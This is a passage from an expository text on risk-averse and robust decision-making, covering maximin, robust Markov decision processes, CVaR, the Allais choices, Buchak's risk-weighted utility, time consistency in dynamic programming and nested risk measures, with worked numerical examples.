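The last value, 2.75, is also the certainty equivalent for an expected-utility agent with $U(x) = \sqrt{x}$. That agent takes the sure 5 because each additional unit is worth less to it than the one before, while the risk-weighted agent values every unit equally but wants to be sure of getting something.

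The two kinds of agent choose differently when 100 is added to every outcome. The choice is then between a sure 105 and an even chance of 111 or 100. The square-root agent values this gamble at about 105.4 and accepts it, because its utility function is nearly linear in that range. The risk-weighted agent values it at 102.75 and still refuses.

### Bad luck, wrong models and neglected objectives

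So far, the "worst case" has been an unlucky outcome that the agent guards against, knowing the probabilities. The agent may also be unsure of the probabilities, or have several objectives and want to protect the one that does worst.

For bad luck over many steps, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) uses a version of the Bellman equation in which the worst possible next state always follows. In terms of rewards, the equation is

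$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s'} v(s') \,\Big]$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that can follow. Consider the can-collecting robot again, and treat its average of two cans per search as certain. A search on a high battery now always drains it. The value of a high battery is 11 and that of a low one 10, so the robot searches once and then waits for cans forever, without ever recharging. With the real probabilities, this policy has an expected return of 11.8 from a high battery. The standard policy has one of 13.8.

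#### Robust decision processes

A robust Markov decision process replaces the known transition probabilities with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible ones, the uncertainty set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the idea to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the least favourable member of the set:

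$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[G]$$

*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes such an agent as risk-neutral but averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities. If it knows the chance of 11 is one half, it accepts the gamble. If the chance could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest expected return is 4.4, so it takes the sure 5.

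This agent is usually less pessimistic than one that always expects the worst next state. Suppose the robot knows only that searching with a high battery leaves the battery high with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. It plans for 0.3, values a high battery at 12.3 and still recharges. It would stop recharging only if it considered probabilities below 1/9 plausible.

Philosophers and economists call the same rule Γ-maximin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) applies it to choices devised by Daniel Ellsberg. In a standard version, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and a correct bet wins 100 dollars. A bet on red has a one-third chance of winning, while a bet on black may have none, so the rule favours red. But a bet on "black or yellow" has a two-thirds chance, while "red or yellow" may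 have only one third, so the rule favours "black or yellow". Many people share both preferences, but no single set of probabilities fits them, because black would have to be both less likely and more likely than red.

For general uncertainty sets, even evaluating a fixed policy against the worst model is NP-hard. Researchers therefore often assume rectangularity, which lets an imaginary adversary choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. This makes planning manageable but can make the agent too cautious, since the adversary may choose the worst case at every step.

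#### CVaR as distrust of the model

CVaR has two equivalent definitions. It is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, and it is also the lowest expected value the agent can get if an adversary may change the probabilities, as long as no outcome becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{Q \,\leq\, P/\alpha} \mathbb{E}_Q[X]$$

For the gamble with $\alpha = 0.9$, the adversary can raise the chance of 0 from 0.5 to $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.556$. This lowers the expected return to $0.444 \times 11 \approx 4.89$, the same value as before. Mathematicians call two such descriptions dual.

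*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this to sequences of steps. The adversary may multiply the transition probabilities by some factor at every step, but the product of these factors along any sequence of events may not exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the adversary can double the probability of bad luck at two steps or quadruple it at one. A rectangular set that allowed doubling at every step would let it make ten misfortunes in a row 1,024 times as likely. CVaR therefore protects against a limited number of errors in the model, and is much less cautious than a rule that allows an error at every step.

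The equivalence applies to evaluating a given policy, which is different from finding the best one. Chow and colleagues claimed that their algorithm finds the best policy, but Hau and colleagues disproved this, as a later section explains.

Because of the duality, an observer may be unable to tell whether an agent dislikes bad luck or distrusts its model. More evidence can reveal the difference. After watching ten thousand coin flips, an agent that had doubted the coin has little doubt left and accepts the gamble, while an agent that cares about the worst nine tenths of outcomes still declines it.

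#### The worst-served objective

Skalse and Abate consider agents with several reward functions. Their MaxMin objective scores a policy by its lowest expected return, $\min_i J_i(\pi)$, where $J_i$ is the expected return under the $i$-th reward function. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several reward functions only if a fixed weighted sum of those functions also can. They compare this result with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities as the measure of a group's welfare.

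An example shows why no weighted sum works for MaxMin. A drone can deliver ten parcels to a northern village, ten to a southern one, or only four to each, because flying to both takes longer. It can also stay at its base. MaxMin scores staying there and both one-village options at 0, since at least one village gets nothing. A weighted sum gives ten northern parcels the same score as none only if northern parcels have a weight of 0, and likewise for southern parcels. But then four parcels for each village would also score 0, and MaxMin scores that plan at 4. In general, MaxMin is expressible only if one objective has the lowest expected return under every policy, in which case the others never matter.

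MaxMin does not guarantee that both villages get something on any given day. If the drone tosses a coin and takes ten parcels to one village, each village gets five on average, so under MaxMin the coin toss scores higher than always delivering four to each. A designer who wants to protect the worse-off village every day has to take the minimum for each day and then average those minimums. The coin toss then scores 0 and the even split scores 4.

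The same calculation applies when a designer has several candidate reward functions and doesn't know which is right. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to robust planning, covers uncertain rewards and the objective a policy serves worst, as well as uncertain transitions.

### Which axioms fail

Maximin violates continuity. Suppose the possible outcomes are 10, 1 and 0. Continuity requires that a gamble between 10 and 0 be as good as a sure 1 at some probability of getting 10. But for a maximin agent, the gamble is worth 0 at every probability below 1, and 10 when the probability is 1. A designer can't reproduce maximin by attaching a large penalty to the bad outcome, because a standard agent will accept the risk of any finite penalty if it is unlikely enough.

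The agent also violates independence. It prefers a sure 5 to a sure 3, but is indifferent between them if a coin flip may replace either with 0.

CVaR satisfies continuity. With $\alpha = 0.1$, for instance, a 91% chance of 10 is as good as a sure 1. But it violates independence whenever $\alpha$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the agent prefers the sure 5 to the gamble, which is worth 4.89, but this preference changes if a coin decides whether the agent gets its choice or a sure 20.

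| Option, with an even chance of 20 instead | Mean of the worst 90% |
|---|---|
| Sure 5 | $(0.5 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 20)/0.9 \approx 11.67$ |
| Gamble of 11 or 0 | $(0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 11 + 0.4 \times 20)/0.9 \approx 11.94$ |

The agent's preference has reversed. CVaR leaves out the best tenth of the outcomes. In the original choice these were 11s, but after the mixture they are 20s, so CVaR now includes all of the 11s.

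A more cautious agent with $\alpha = 0.1$ does the same. It prefers a sure 5 to a 94% chance of 11 (otherwise 0), which it values at 4.4. When each option is mixed evenly with a sure 20, it values the gamble at 7.7 and the other option at 5, so its preference reverses.

Both rules also violate temporal γ-indifference, the axiom that makes the utility of a history a Markov return. Take a transition $t$ with a reward of 1, and two futures $A$ and $B$ with undiscounted returns of 10 and 0. The axiom requires indifference between a mixture of 11 ($t$ then $A$) and 0 ($B$ alone) and a mixture of 1 ($t$ then $B$) and 10 ($A$ alone). Under maximin, the first mixture is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. Setting $\gamma(t) = 0$ doesn't help, since the agent would then have to be indifferent between 11 and 1. Under CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$, the two mixtures are equally good only if $\gamma(t) = 0.1$.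 But if $A$ is worth 1 instead of 10, $\gamma(t)$ has to be about 0.053, so no single value of $\gamma(t)$ satisfies the axiom in both cases.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people violate independence. Buchak's version uses these lotteries:

- $L_1$: a 10% chance of 5 million dollars, otherwise nothing
- $L_2$: an 11% chance of 1 million, otherwise nothing
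- $L_3$: an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- $L_4$: 1 million for certain

Most people prefer $L_1$ to $L_2$, because its prize is five times as large and its chance of winning is only slightly smaller. Most also prefer $L_4$ to $L_3$, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have had a million.

No utility function fits both preferences. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, and let $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of winning 1 million and 5 million. The first preference requires $0.1\,u_5 > 0.11\,u_1$. The second requires $u_1 > 0.89\,u_1 + 0.1\,u_5$, which simplifies to $0.11\,u_1 > 0.1\,u_5$. These inequalities contradict each other, however rich or cautious the person is.

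One can see the role of independence by drawing one of a hundred tickets to decide each lottery.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 0 | 5 million | 0 |
| $L_2$ | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| $L_3$ | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| $L_4$ | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery the person chooses. On the first eleven tickets, $L_1$ is identical to $L_3$ and $L_2$ to $L_4$. If the shared payoffs don't affect preferences, someone who prefers $L_1$ to $L_2$ must also prefer $L_3$ to $L_4$. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle is a version of this requirement for events instead of lotteries.

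Risk-weighted utility can reproduce the common pattern. With $r(p) = p^2$, raising the chance of winning something from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021 to the weight of the prize, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199, more than nine times as much. The agent makes both common choices if 5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times as good as 1 million. If utility were proportional to money, 5 million would be five times as good and the agent would prefer $L_3$ to the sure million, so this risk function reproduces the pattern only if money also has diminishing value.

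Simpler worst-case rules do not fit the pattern. A maximin agent chooses $L_4$ but is indifferent between $L_1$ and $L_2$, which both have a minimum of 0. CVaR never yields both common preferences, whatever $\alpha$ and the utilities of the prizes. It gives equal weight to every percentage point within the outcomes it counts, so the step from 99% to 100% cannot matter more than the step from 10% to 11%. If it excludes so many of the best outcomes that the 10% chance of 5 million doesn't count, the agent no longer prefers $L_1$. Violating independence is therefore not enough to explain how people choose.

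#### Buchak's defence

Buchak argues that the common pattern can be rational. On the standard view, an agent needs to determine only how much it values each outcome and how likely each outcome is. Buchak thinks it must also decide how to pursue its aims when it can't be sure of achieving them all. One person may want to secure a decent minimum, while another with the same values and beliefs may give up some security for a chance of something much better. Expected utility theory requires everyone to make this decision the same way, with $r(p) = p$, but Buchak sees no more reason for a single correct attitude to risk than for a single correct set of desires.

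Critics might suspect that such an agent either values money inconsistently or believes that bad outcomes are more likely than they are. Buchak's theory excludes both. The agent has one utility for each outcome and stable probabilities, and only an outcome's position in the gamble affects its weight. Suppose $r(½) = 1/3$ and utility is money. The agent is then willing to lose 20 dollars on tails to gain 10 on heads if heads is the worse result:

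- 10 on heads and 150 on tails is as good as 0 on heads and 170 on tails. Both are worth 56.7.
- 110 on heads and 50 on tails is worse than 100 on heads and 70 on tails. The values are 70 and 80.

In both comparisons, the first option pays 10 dollars more on heads and 20 dollars less on tails, but in the second comparison the 20 dollars come from the worse result. Buchak compares this to transfers between people, where one might accept taking 20 dollars from the best-off person to give 10 to the worst-off without accepting the reverse. Her theory replaces the usual separability axiom with a weaker one that applies only to gambles in which the possible events have the same order from worst to best.

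Separating risk from the value of money also avoids Rabin's argument in its original form. An agent with $r(½) = 0.47$ and utility proportional to money refuses an even chance of losing 10 dollars or gaining 11 at every level of wealth, but accepts an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 113.

Defenders of expected utility can instead redescribe the outcomes, as with the parent's coin toss. Getting nothing in $L_3$ also brings the regret of having passed up a certain million, so it is a different outcome from getting nothing in $L_1$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same worry about triviality applies here.

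### How much should the worst case count?

One objection to maximin is that a negligible chance of a bad outcome can determine the agent's choice. The agent prefers a sure reward of 1 to a gamble that yields 0 with a one-in-a-billion chance and a million otherwise. In a realistic environment, nearly every policy has some tiny chance of disaster, so maximin may rank them all equally.

CVaR limits the influence of rare outcomes. With $\alpha = 0.05$, an outcome's weight is at most 20 times its probability, so a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the million lowers the CVaR by only two cents. But CVaR ignores the best outcomes. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a gamble with a 10% chance of 0 has a CVaR of 0, whether the other 90% brings 10 or 1,000. An agent can avoid this by maximising a mixture of the mean and CVaR, a variant Chow and colleagues mention, or by using expected return to break ties. *Risk-Sensitive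 and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* takes the second approach and finds policies with a better expected value and the same CVaR. Risk-weighted utility also avoids the problem if its risk function always increases, because improving any possible outcome then makes the gamble better.

Violating independence also makes an agent exploitable. Suppose an agent with $\alpha = 0.9$ holds a ticket that pays 20 on heads and 5 on tails, which it values at 11.67. A trader offers to replace the 5 with the gamble of 11 or 0 for a fee of 0.2. The agent accepts, since the new ticket is worth 11.94 before the fee. If the coin lands tails, the trader offers to change the gamble back into a sure 5 for another 0.1. The agent now values the gamble at 4.89, so it accepts again. It ends with 19.8 on heads or 4.7 on tails, although it could have had 20 or 5 by refusing both trades.

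Briggs (2015) raises this problem for risk-weighted utility in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, arguing that violating the principle can lead an agent to a strategy that is worse than an available alternative in every possible state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites a 1988 proof by the economist Peter Hammond that anyone who departs from expected utility must either choose inconsistently over time or let something other than consequences affect their choices.

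The agent can protect itself by thinking ahead. If it foresees that it will change the gamble back, it refuses the first trade, which would only cost it money. But foresight also means that an agent that can choose before the toss would pay up to 0.28 not to see the coin first, because it knows that it would take the 5 after seeing it. Alternatively, the agent can adopt a plan and stick to it. A later section compares these strategies. Buchak maintains that Briggs's argument does not show that risk-weighted agents are irrational, but grants that it reveals some drawbacks of the theory. One is that such an agent loses a useful tool for simplifying its decisions.

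The exploitation argument seems stronger against a design than against a person's values. A designer whose system will trade repeatedly with others has good reason to avoid a rule that is certain to lose money. But a person who cares about security may reasonably answer that the risk of exploitation is a reason to trade carefully, not to stop caring about security.

How much a worst-case rule affects behaviour also depends on how many choices the agent considers together. The total from a thousand independent gambles of 11 or 0 is usually close to 5,500. An agent with $r(p) = p^2$ values this total at about 5,400, and an agent that averages the worst tenth values it at about 5,195. Both would prefer the thousand gambles to a sure 5,000, though they would take a sure 5 over a single gamble. The maximin agent would still take the sure 5,000, because it could lose every gamble. Unless it used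 maximin, an agent that always considered its whole life at once would therefore act much like a maximiser of expected return in small, independent choices.

Thoma and Weisberg (2019) raise a related objection in *No escape from Allais*. They argue that Buchak's theory applies only when the outcomes include everything the agent cares about, and that it then struggles to produce the common Allais preferences. A million dollars is not a complete outcome, since the winner's later life could go well or badly. The "certain" million is therefore a gamble over possible lives, so a theory that explains the preference for $L_4$ by the special weight of certainty cannot rely on the million being certain.

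## Consistency over time and planning step by step

An agent's preferences are time consistent if a plan it judges best at the start is still judged best when the later steps arrive, provided nothing has happened that the plan didn't allow for. Expected return has this property, which also lets an agent find its best policy one step at a time, but most of the alternatives lack it.

### Planning backwards

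Suppose an episode begins with a coin toss. Heads gives a return of 6 and ends the episode. On tails, the agent chooses between a certain return of 4 and a gamble with equal chances of returning 3 or 10.

Dynamic programming begins with the last choice. The gamble has a mean of 6.5, so the standard agent prefers it to the 4, and the value of the state after tails is 6.5. Without discounting, the Bellman equation then gives the value of the start:

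$$v(\text{start}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(4,\; 6.5) = 6.25$$

When the agent decides what to do after tails, it can ignore what would have happened after heads. Whatever the reward after heads, a higher value after tails raises the value at the start, so the best choice after tails is always part of the best overall plan. With 20 such two-way choices there are about a million plans, but the agent can find the best one with only 20 comparisons.

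A constant discount factor preserves this property because it scales all later options by the same factor. Other kinds of discounting can break it even without risk. *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists* (Backus, Routledge and Zin, 2004) describes an agent that applies one extra discount to everything after the present. If that discount is one half and there is no other, the agent prefers a reward of 15 in two days to a reward of 10 tomorrow, since they count as 7.5 and 5. A day later it takes the 10, which now counts in full, while the 15 still counts as 7.5.

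### A reversal under CVaR

Now let the agent maximise CVaR with $\alpha = 0.5$, the mean of the worst half of outcomes.

| Plan for tails | Possible returns | Score before the toss | Score after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | 6 (50%), 4 (50%) | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble | 6 (50%), 3 (25%), 10 (25%) | 4.5 | 3 |

Before the toss, the worst half of outcomes under the gamble consists of the 3s and an equal share of 6s, which average 4.5, so the agent plans to gamble. Once the coin lands tails, a 6 is no longer possible and the worst half is all 3s, so the agent takes the sure 4 instead.

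The agent's original plan depended on the reward that heads would have given. If heads had given 4.5, the gamble would have scored only 3.75 before the toss, and the agent would have planned from the start to take the 4. This is the earlier violation of independence occurring over time, because the best way to continue changes merely because the agent has reached the point where it must choose.

Backward planning goes wrong for the same reason. It starts with the choice after tails, selects the 4 because it scores higher there, and discards the gamble. The resulting plan scores 4 at the start, although another plan scores 4.5.

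### What dynamic programming can optimise

Ordinary dynamic programming keeps one number per state. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps the whole probability distribution of returns, but Marthe and colleagues prove that this extra information doesn't solve the problem.

They consider tasks with a finite number of steps and no discounting. Their idealised algorithm works backwards. In each state, it computes the full distribution of returns for every action, keeps the distribution with the best score and discards the others. In the coin example, the algorithm has the full distribution for the gamble between 3 and 10, but it must keep or discard that gamble before taking into account what happens on heads.

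For this method to find the best policy in every such task, the score must have two properties:

- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never reverses a preference between them. The algorithm needs this because it chooses an action in each state without considering the other states.
- Adding the same amount to every outcome never reverses a preference. The algorithm needs this because it ignores the rewards already received.

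A score with the first property ranks lotteries by some expected utility $\mathbb{E}[U(G)]$, provided that small changes in the distribution of returns change the score only slightly. The second property then determines the shape of $U$. Since adding $c$ to every outcome leaves the ranking unchanged, $U(x+c)$ and $U(x)$ represent the same preferences and can differ only in their zero and unit:

$$U(x+c) = m(c)\,U(x) + b(c)$$

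The slope of $U$ at $x+c$ is therefore $m(c)$ times its slope at $x$. A slope that changes by the same factor over every interval of the same length is either constant or exponential. This leads to Marthe and colleagues' theorem that, among continuous scores of the total return, dynamic programming on the ordinary state is guaranteed to optimise only the mean, exponential utilities, and scores that rank lotteries in the same way as one of these.

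The variance penalty and CVaR lack the first property. A cap on useful meals lacks the second, because whether another meal is worth having depends on how many the agent has eaten. Square-root utility also lacks the second, because the agent becomes less cautious as its total grows. The theorem does not apply to maximin, which is not continuous, and the worst-case Bellman equation from an earlier section finds the best policy for it.

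The theorem is about guarantees, so backward planning may still work with other scores in some tasks. The theorem also assumes that the state contains no record of past rewards. The next section covers what happens when a designer adds one.

Evaluating a given policy is easier than finding the best one, because it doesn't require discarding alternatives. Marthe and colleagues show that an algorithm can approximate a policy's CVaR by storing $N$ representative points for each distribution of returns. Over $H$ steps with rewards in a range of width $\Delta$, the error is at most $H^2\Delta/(2N\alpha)$. In a test with up to 70 steps and 1,000 points, the error was several times smaller than this bound but also grew with the square of the number of steps.

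Some learning algorithms choose actions by applying CVaR-like scores to stored return distributions, even though this can't guarantee the best policy for those scores. Marthe and colleagues note that these algorithms sometimes learn faster and achieve a higher expected return. Changing the score may help by altering how the agent explores, which would make it a useful training technique even for a designer who cares only about expected return.

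#### The exponential recursion

For exponential utility, dynamic programming replaces the average over next states with a certainty equivalent. If $a$ is the degree of risk aversion and $b$ an action with a known reward, the recursion is

$$v(s) = \max_b \Big[\, r(s,b) - \frac{1}{a} \ln \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,b)\, e^{-a\,v(s')} \Big]$$

where $v(s)$ is the certainty equivalent of the best policy from state $s$. Ronald Howard and James Matheson published this approach in 1972. The calculation takes hardly more work than the ordinary Bellman equation.

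Applied to the coin example, the exponential score gives the same choice before and after the toss:

| Risk aversion | Before the toss: sure 4, gamble | After tails: sure 4, gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.1$ | 4.95, **5.95** | 4, **5.90** |
| $a = 1$ | **4.57**, 4.29 | **4**, 3.69 |

The less cautious agent plans to gamble, the more cautious one plans to take the 4, and both follow their plans. Exponential utility thus allows different degrees of risk aversion without reversals, as long as the return is an undiscounted sum.

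### Discounting makes risk aversion fade

Discounting complicates this result because, as an earlier section showed, each step multiplies the agent's risk aversion about its remaining return by $\gamma$. By step $t$, risk aversion has fallen from $a$ to $a\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 35% of its initial value after ten steps.

The reason is that discounting shrinks the stakes. From the start, a gamble between 11 and 0 in ten steps' time looks like a gamble between 3.8 and 0, and an agent with exponential utility is almost indifferent to risk when little is at stake. The recursion therefore has to track the current degree of risk aversion:

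$$v(s,a) = \max_b \Big[\, r(s,b) - \frac{1}{a}\ln \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,b)\, e^{-a\gamma\, v(s',\,\gamma a)} \Big]$$

An agent that follows this recursion sticks to its plan, but it must know how many steps have passed. If it restarts the calculation at each step with the original $a$, it can reverse its choices. With $a = 0.05$, for example, it plans to choose the gamble of 11 or 0 over a sure 5 ten steps from now, but takes the 5 if it restarts the calculation when the choice arrives.

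#### Policies that settle down

A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step, which makes it easier to learn and implement. In *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) show that there may be no optimal stationary policy for discounted exponential utility. But with finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy that becomes stationary after a finite number of steps. This result had appeared in earlier work, but Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner found parts of the proof hard to verify and supplied their own.

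Their argument also shows that, for any discount factor, some stationary policy is optimal both for the standard agent and for every agent whose risk aversion is close enough to zero. Since risk aversion is multiplied by $\gamma$ at each step, it eventually reaches that range. From then on, the initially cautious agent can follow a policy that also maximises expected return.

This may be a serious drawback for a designer who wants a system to remain cautious throughout its operation. An alternative, which Evan Porteus studied in 1975, keeps the degree of risk aversion fixed:

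$$v(s) = \max_b \Big[\, r(s,b) - \frac{\gamma}{a}\ln \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,b)\, e^{-a\,v(s')} \Big]$$

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a recursive criterion in which the agent, at each step, adds its reward to $\gamma$ times the certainty equivalent of the next state's value. Under this criterion, a stationary policy is optimal from every state.

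*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how cautious the fixed version can be. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or take a risk that brings a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of trapping it forever in a state with a reward of −10 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the standard agent takes the risk at every step, because doing so has a value of 0.92. With Porteus's criterion and $a = 0.1$, the risk has a value of about −47.6, so the agent always plays safe.

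If the agent's risk aversion starts at a comparable level but fades, the agent plays safe for about 38 steps and then takes the risk at every step. Being trapped is still as bad as it was at the start, but a loss that late has almost no weight in the original return.

The two criteria therefore represent different preferences. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* reports that they can rank even stationary policies differently. For tasks that always end and have no negative rewards, it shows that the best values under the two criteria differ by at most $K(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is an upper bound on the expected number of steps to the end. These values are averages of exponentials between 0 and 1, so the limit of 0.2 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 20$ is fairly loose. It is tighter when the task is shorter or $\gamma$ is closer to 1.

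The same paper tests two learning algorithms for the fixed version in a grid world with a cliff. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall carries a penalty of 30. The shortest route runs beside the cliff, where the agent slips 2% of the time, while the agent never slips on the route farthest from the cliff. Ordinary learning favours the short route, and so does one of the algorithms when $a$ is 0.0001. When $a$ is 10, both algorithms favour routes farther from the cliff. This suggests that agents can learn the intended caution from experience, although the test used only one small grid.

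### An error in popular CVaR methods

Dynamic programming can't optimise CVaR on the ordinary state, so several researchers added a risk level to the state. Their method imagines an adversary who divides the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes among the possible next states, which determines the fraction of each next state's outcomes that counts as the worst. For a given policy, the least favourable division gives the correct CVaR.

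Chow and colleagues, whose duality result an earlier section described, used this decomposition in 2015 to search for the best policy. Hau and colleagues show that the search contains an error. The correct problem is to choose a policy and then let the adversary choose the least favourable division. The algorithm reverses this order, so it can choose a different action for each division. In symbols, with $f(\pi, \zeta)$ for the score of policy $\pi$ under division $\zeta$,

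$$\max_\pi \min_\zeta f(\pi, \zeta) \;\leq\; \min_\zeta \max_\pi f(\pi, \zeta)$$

The algorithm treats the two sides as equal, but the right side can be larger. In the coin example, this happens because the adversary chooses what share of the worst half comes from tails, and the rest comes from heads.

| Share from tails | Score of the sure 4 | Score of the gamble | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
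| 1/2 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 7/12 | 4.83 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The CVaR of each action is the lowest number in its column, 4 for the sure option and 4.5 for the gamble. The best achievable score is therefore 4.5. The flawed method instead takes the higher number in each row and then the lowest of these, which gives 4.83. No policy achieves this, because the agent must act without knowing which division the adversary will choose. The two actions tie at the division the method selects, so it might recommend the worse one.

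The gap can be much larger. In the counterexample by Hau and colleagues, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. The first gives a reward of 10. In the second, the agent can take 0 or accept a gamble with a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the method computes a CVaR of 4, but the best policy, which declines the gamble, has a CVaR of 0, and accepting the gamble gives −14.

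A finer grid of risk levels doesn't fix the error, which comes from the order of the two choices. The error affects several later methods built on the same decomposition, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues suspect that researchers overlooked it because the decomposition does work for evaluating a fixed policy. A similar decomposition for value at risk is valid for finding the best policy, because the choice of policy and the choice of division are both maximisations, so their order makes no difference.

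The problem affects policies as well as values. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) constructs a task in which no single policy that depends on the risk level is optimal for all starting levels, because different levels require incompatible actions. The decomposition still has practical appeal, according to the paper. A designer who uses it to find a policy should evaluate that policy separately rather than rely on the value the decomposition gives.

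### Commit, re-plan or measure risk at every step

Even with a correct algorithm, an agent that maximises CVaR has to decide what to do when its preferences change. In the coin example, it has three main options.

The agent can commit to its first plan and gamble after tails. This plan has the best score at the start, 4.5. The choice is hard to justify after the coin has landed, because the agent would then rather have the 4 and can no longer get the 6. A designer can fairly easily enforce commitment by preventing the machine from re-planning. Commitment may also suit a designer who cares about the distribution of results over many episodes, because that distribution includes the episodes in which the coin lands heads.

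The agent can instead re-plan and take the 4. Each choice looks best when the agent makes it, but the resulting behaviour scores only 4 by the agent's original standard. An agent that foresees this would accept a loss of up to 0.5 before the toss to have the sure 4 removed from its options. An agent that re-plans avoids actions it no longer prefers, but extra options can harm it.

The third option is to change the objective to a nested risk measure, which applies the risk measure afresh at every step. The agent first scores what can happen after each next state, then applies the same measure to those scores. In the coin example, the sure 4 scores 6 after heads and 4 after tails, so its nested CVaR is 4. The gamble scores 6 and 3, so its nested CVaR is 3. The agent therefore prefers the sure 4 both before and after the toss.

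*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) explains that applying an ordinary risk measure to the whole remaining future at each step easily leads to inconsistent behaviour. Nesting avoids this. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) defines a risk measure as time-consistent if, whenever two sequences of costs are identical until some later time and the first is riskier from then on, the first is also riskier now. Andrzej Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that time-consistent risk measures have a nested form. Conversely, a designer can obtain a time-consistent measure by choosing a suitable risk measure for each step and nesting them.

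#### How caution accumulates

The drawback of nesting is that caution compounds with each step. For ten fair coin tosses that each bring 0 or 1, the expected total is 5, and the mean of the worst half of totals is about 3.8. But if the agent observes the tosses one at a time and applies CVaR with $\alpha = 0.5$ after each, the score is 0, because the worst half of each toss's outcomes is 0. The agent values the sequence as if all ten tosses would bring 0, which has a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

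This agent plans as if an adversary could double the probability of bad luck at every step. A designer can make it less cautious by raising $\alpha$. At 0.9, each toss scores 0.44 and the ten together score about 4.4. But 0.9 no longer describes a fraction of the total outcomes, so it is harder to say how much protection it provides.

The score also depends on when the agent learns the results. If it learned the outcome of all ten tosses at once, nested CVaR would be 3.8 instead of 0, even though the possible totals and their probabilities would be the same. Nested CVaR therefore doesn't contradict the theorem of Marthe and colleagues, which covers only scores computed from the distribution of total return. Exponential utility without discounting is unusual in not depending on this timing, because applying its certainty equivalent step by step gives the same result as applying it once to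 the total.

A designer needs some reason besides time consistency to choose an attitude to risk, because many kinds of behaviour are compatible with it. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that if no other policy is uniformly better than a given policy, one can construct step-by-step risk measures under which the given policy is time consistent.

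### Risk and unevenness over time

Economists use a related recursion to separate two preferences that discounted expected utility combines. A person may dislike not knowing how much they will have to live on, and they may also dislike having a lot one day and little the next, even if they know it is coming.

An agent that maximises the expected sum of $\sqrt{c_t}$, where $c_t$ is its consumption on day $t$, is as averse to uneven consumption across days as it is to risk. If the two days are weighted equally, it is indifferent between a guaranteed 11 on one day and 0 on the next, and a coin toss that gives it either 11 on both days or 0 on both. The square root reduces the value of large amounts in the same way whether they occur on some days or in some outcomes.

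David Kreps and Evan Porteus separated the two preferences in 1978, and Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin extended their approach in 1989. In a common version given by Backus and colleagues, the agent combines its present consumption with the certainty equivalent of its future utility:

$$U_t = \Big[(1-\gamma)\,c_t^{\,\rho} + \gamma\,\mu(U_{t+1})^{\rho}\Big]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \mu(U) = \big(\mathbb{E}[U^{\kappa}]\big)^{1/\kappa}$$

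The parameter $\rho$ measures tolerance for unevenness over time, and $\kappa$ measures tolerance for risk. In both cases, a value of 1 means the agent is indifferent, and lower values mean a stronger dislike. If $\kappa = \rho$, the model reduces to discounted expected utility.

The next table gives the utility of the two plans when both days have equal weight. The coin toss takes place before the first day.

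| Agent | 11 on one day, 0 on the other | Even chance of 11 on both days or 0 on both |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes both equally ($\rho = \kappa = ½$) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Dislikes only risk ($\rho = 1$, $\kappa = ½$) | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| Dislikes only unevenness ($\rho = ½$, $\kappa = 1$) | 2.75 | 5.5 |

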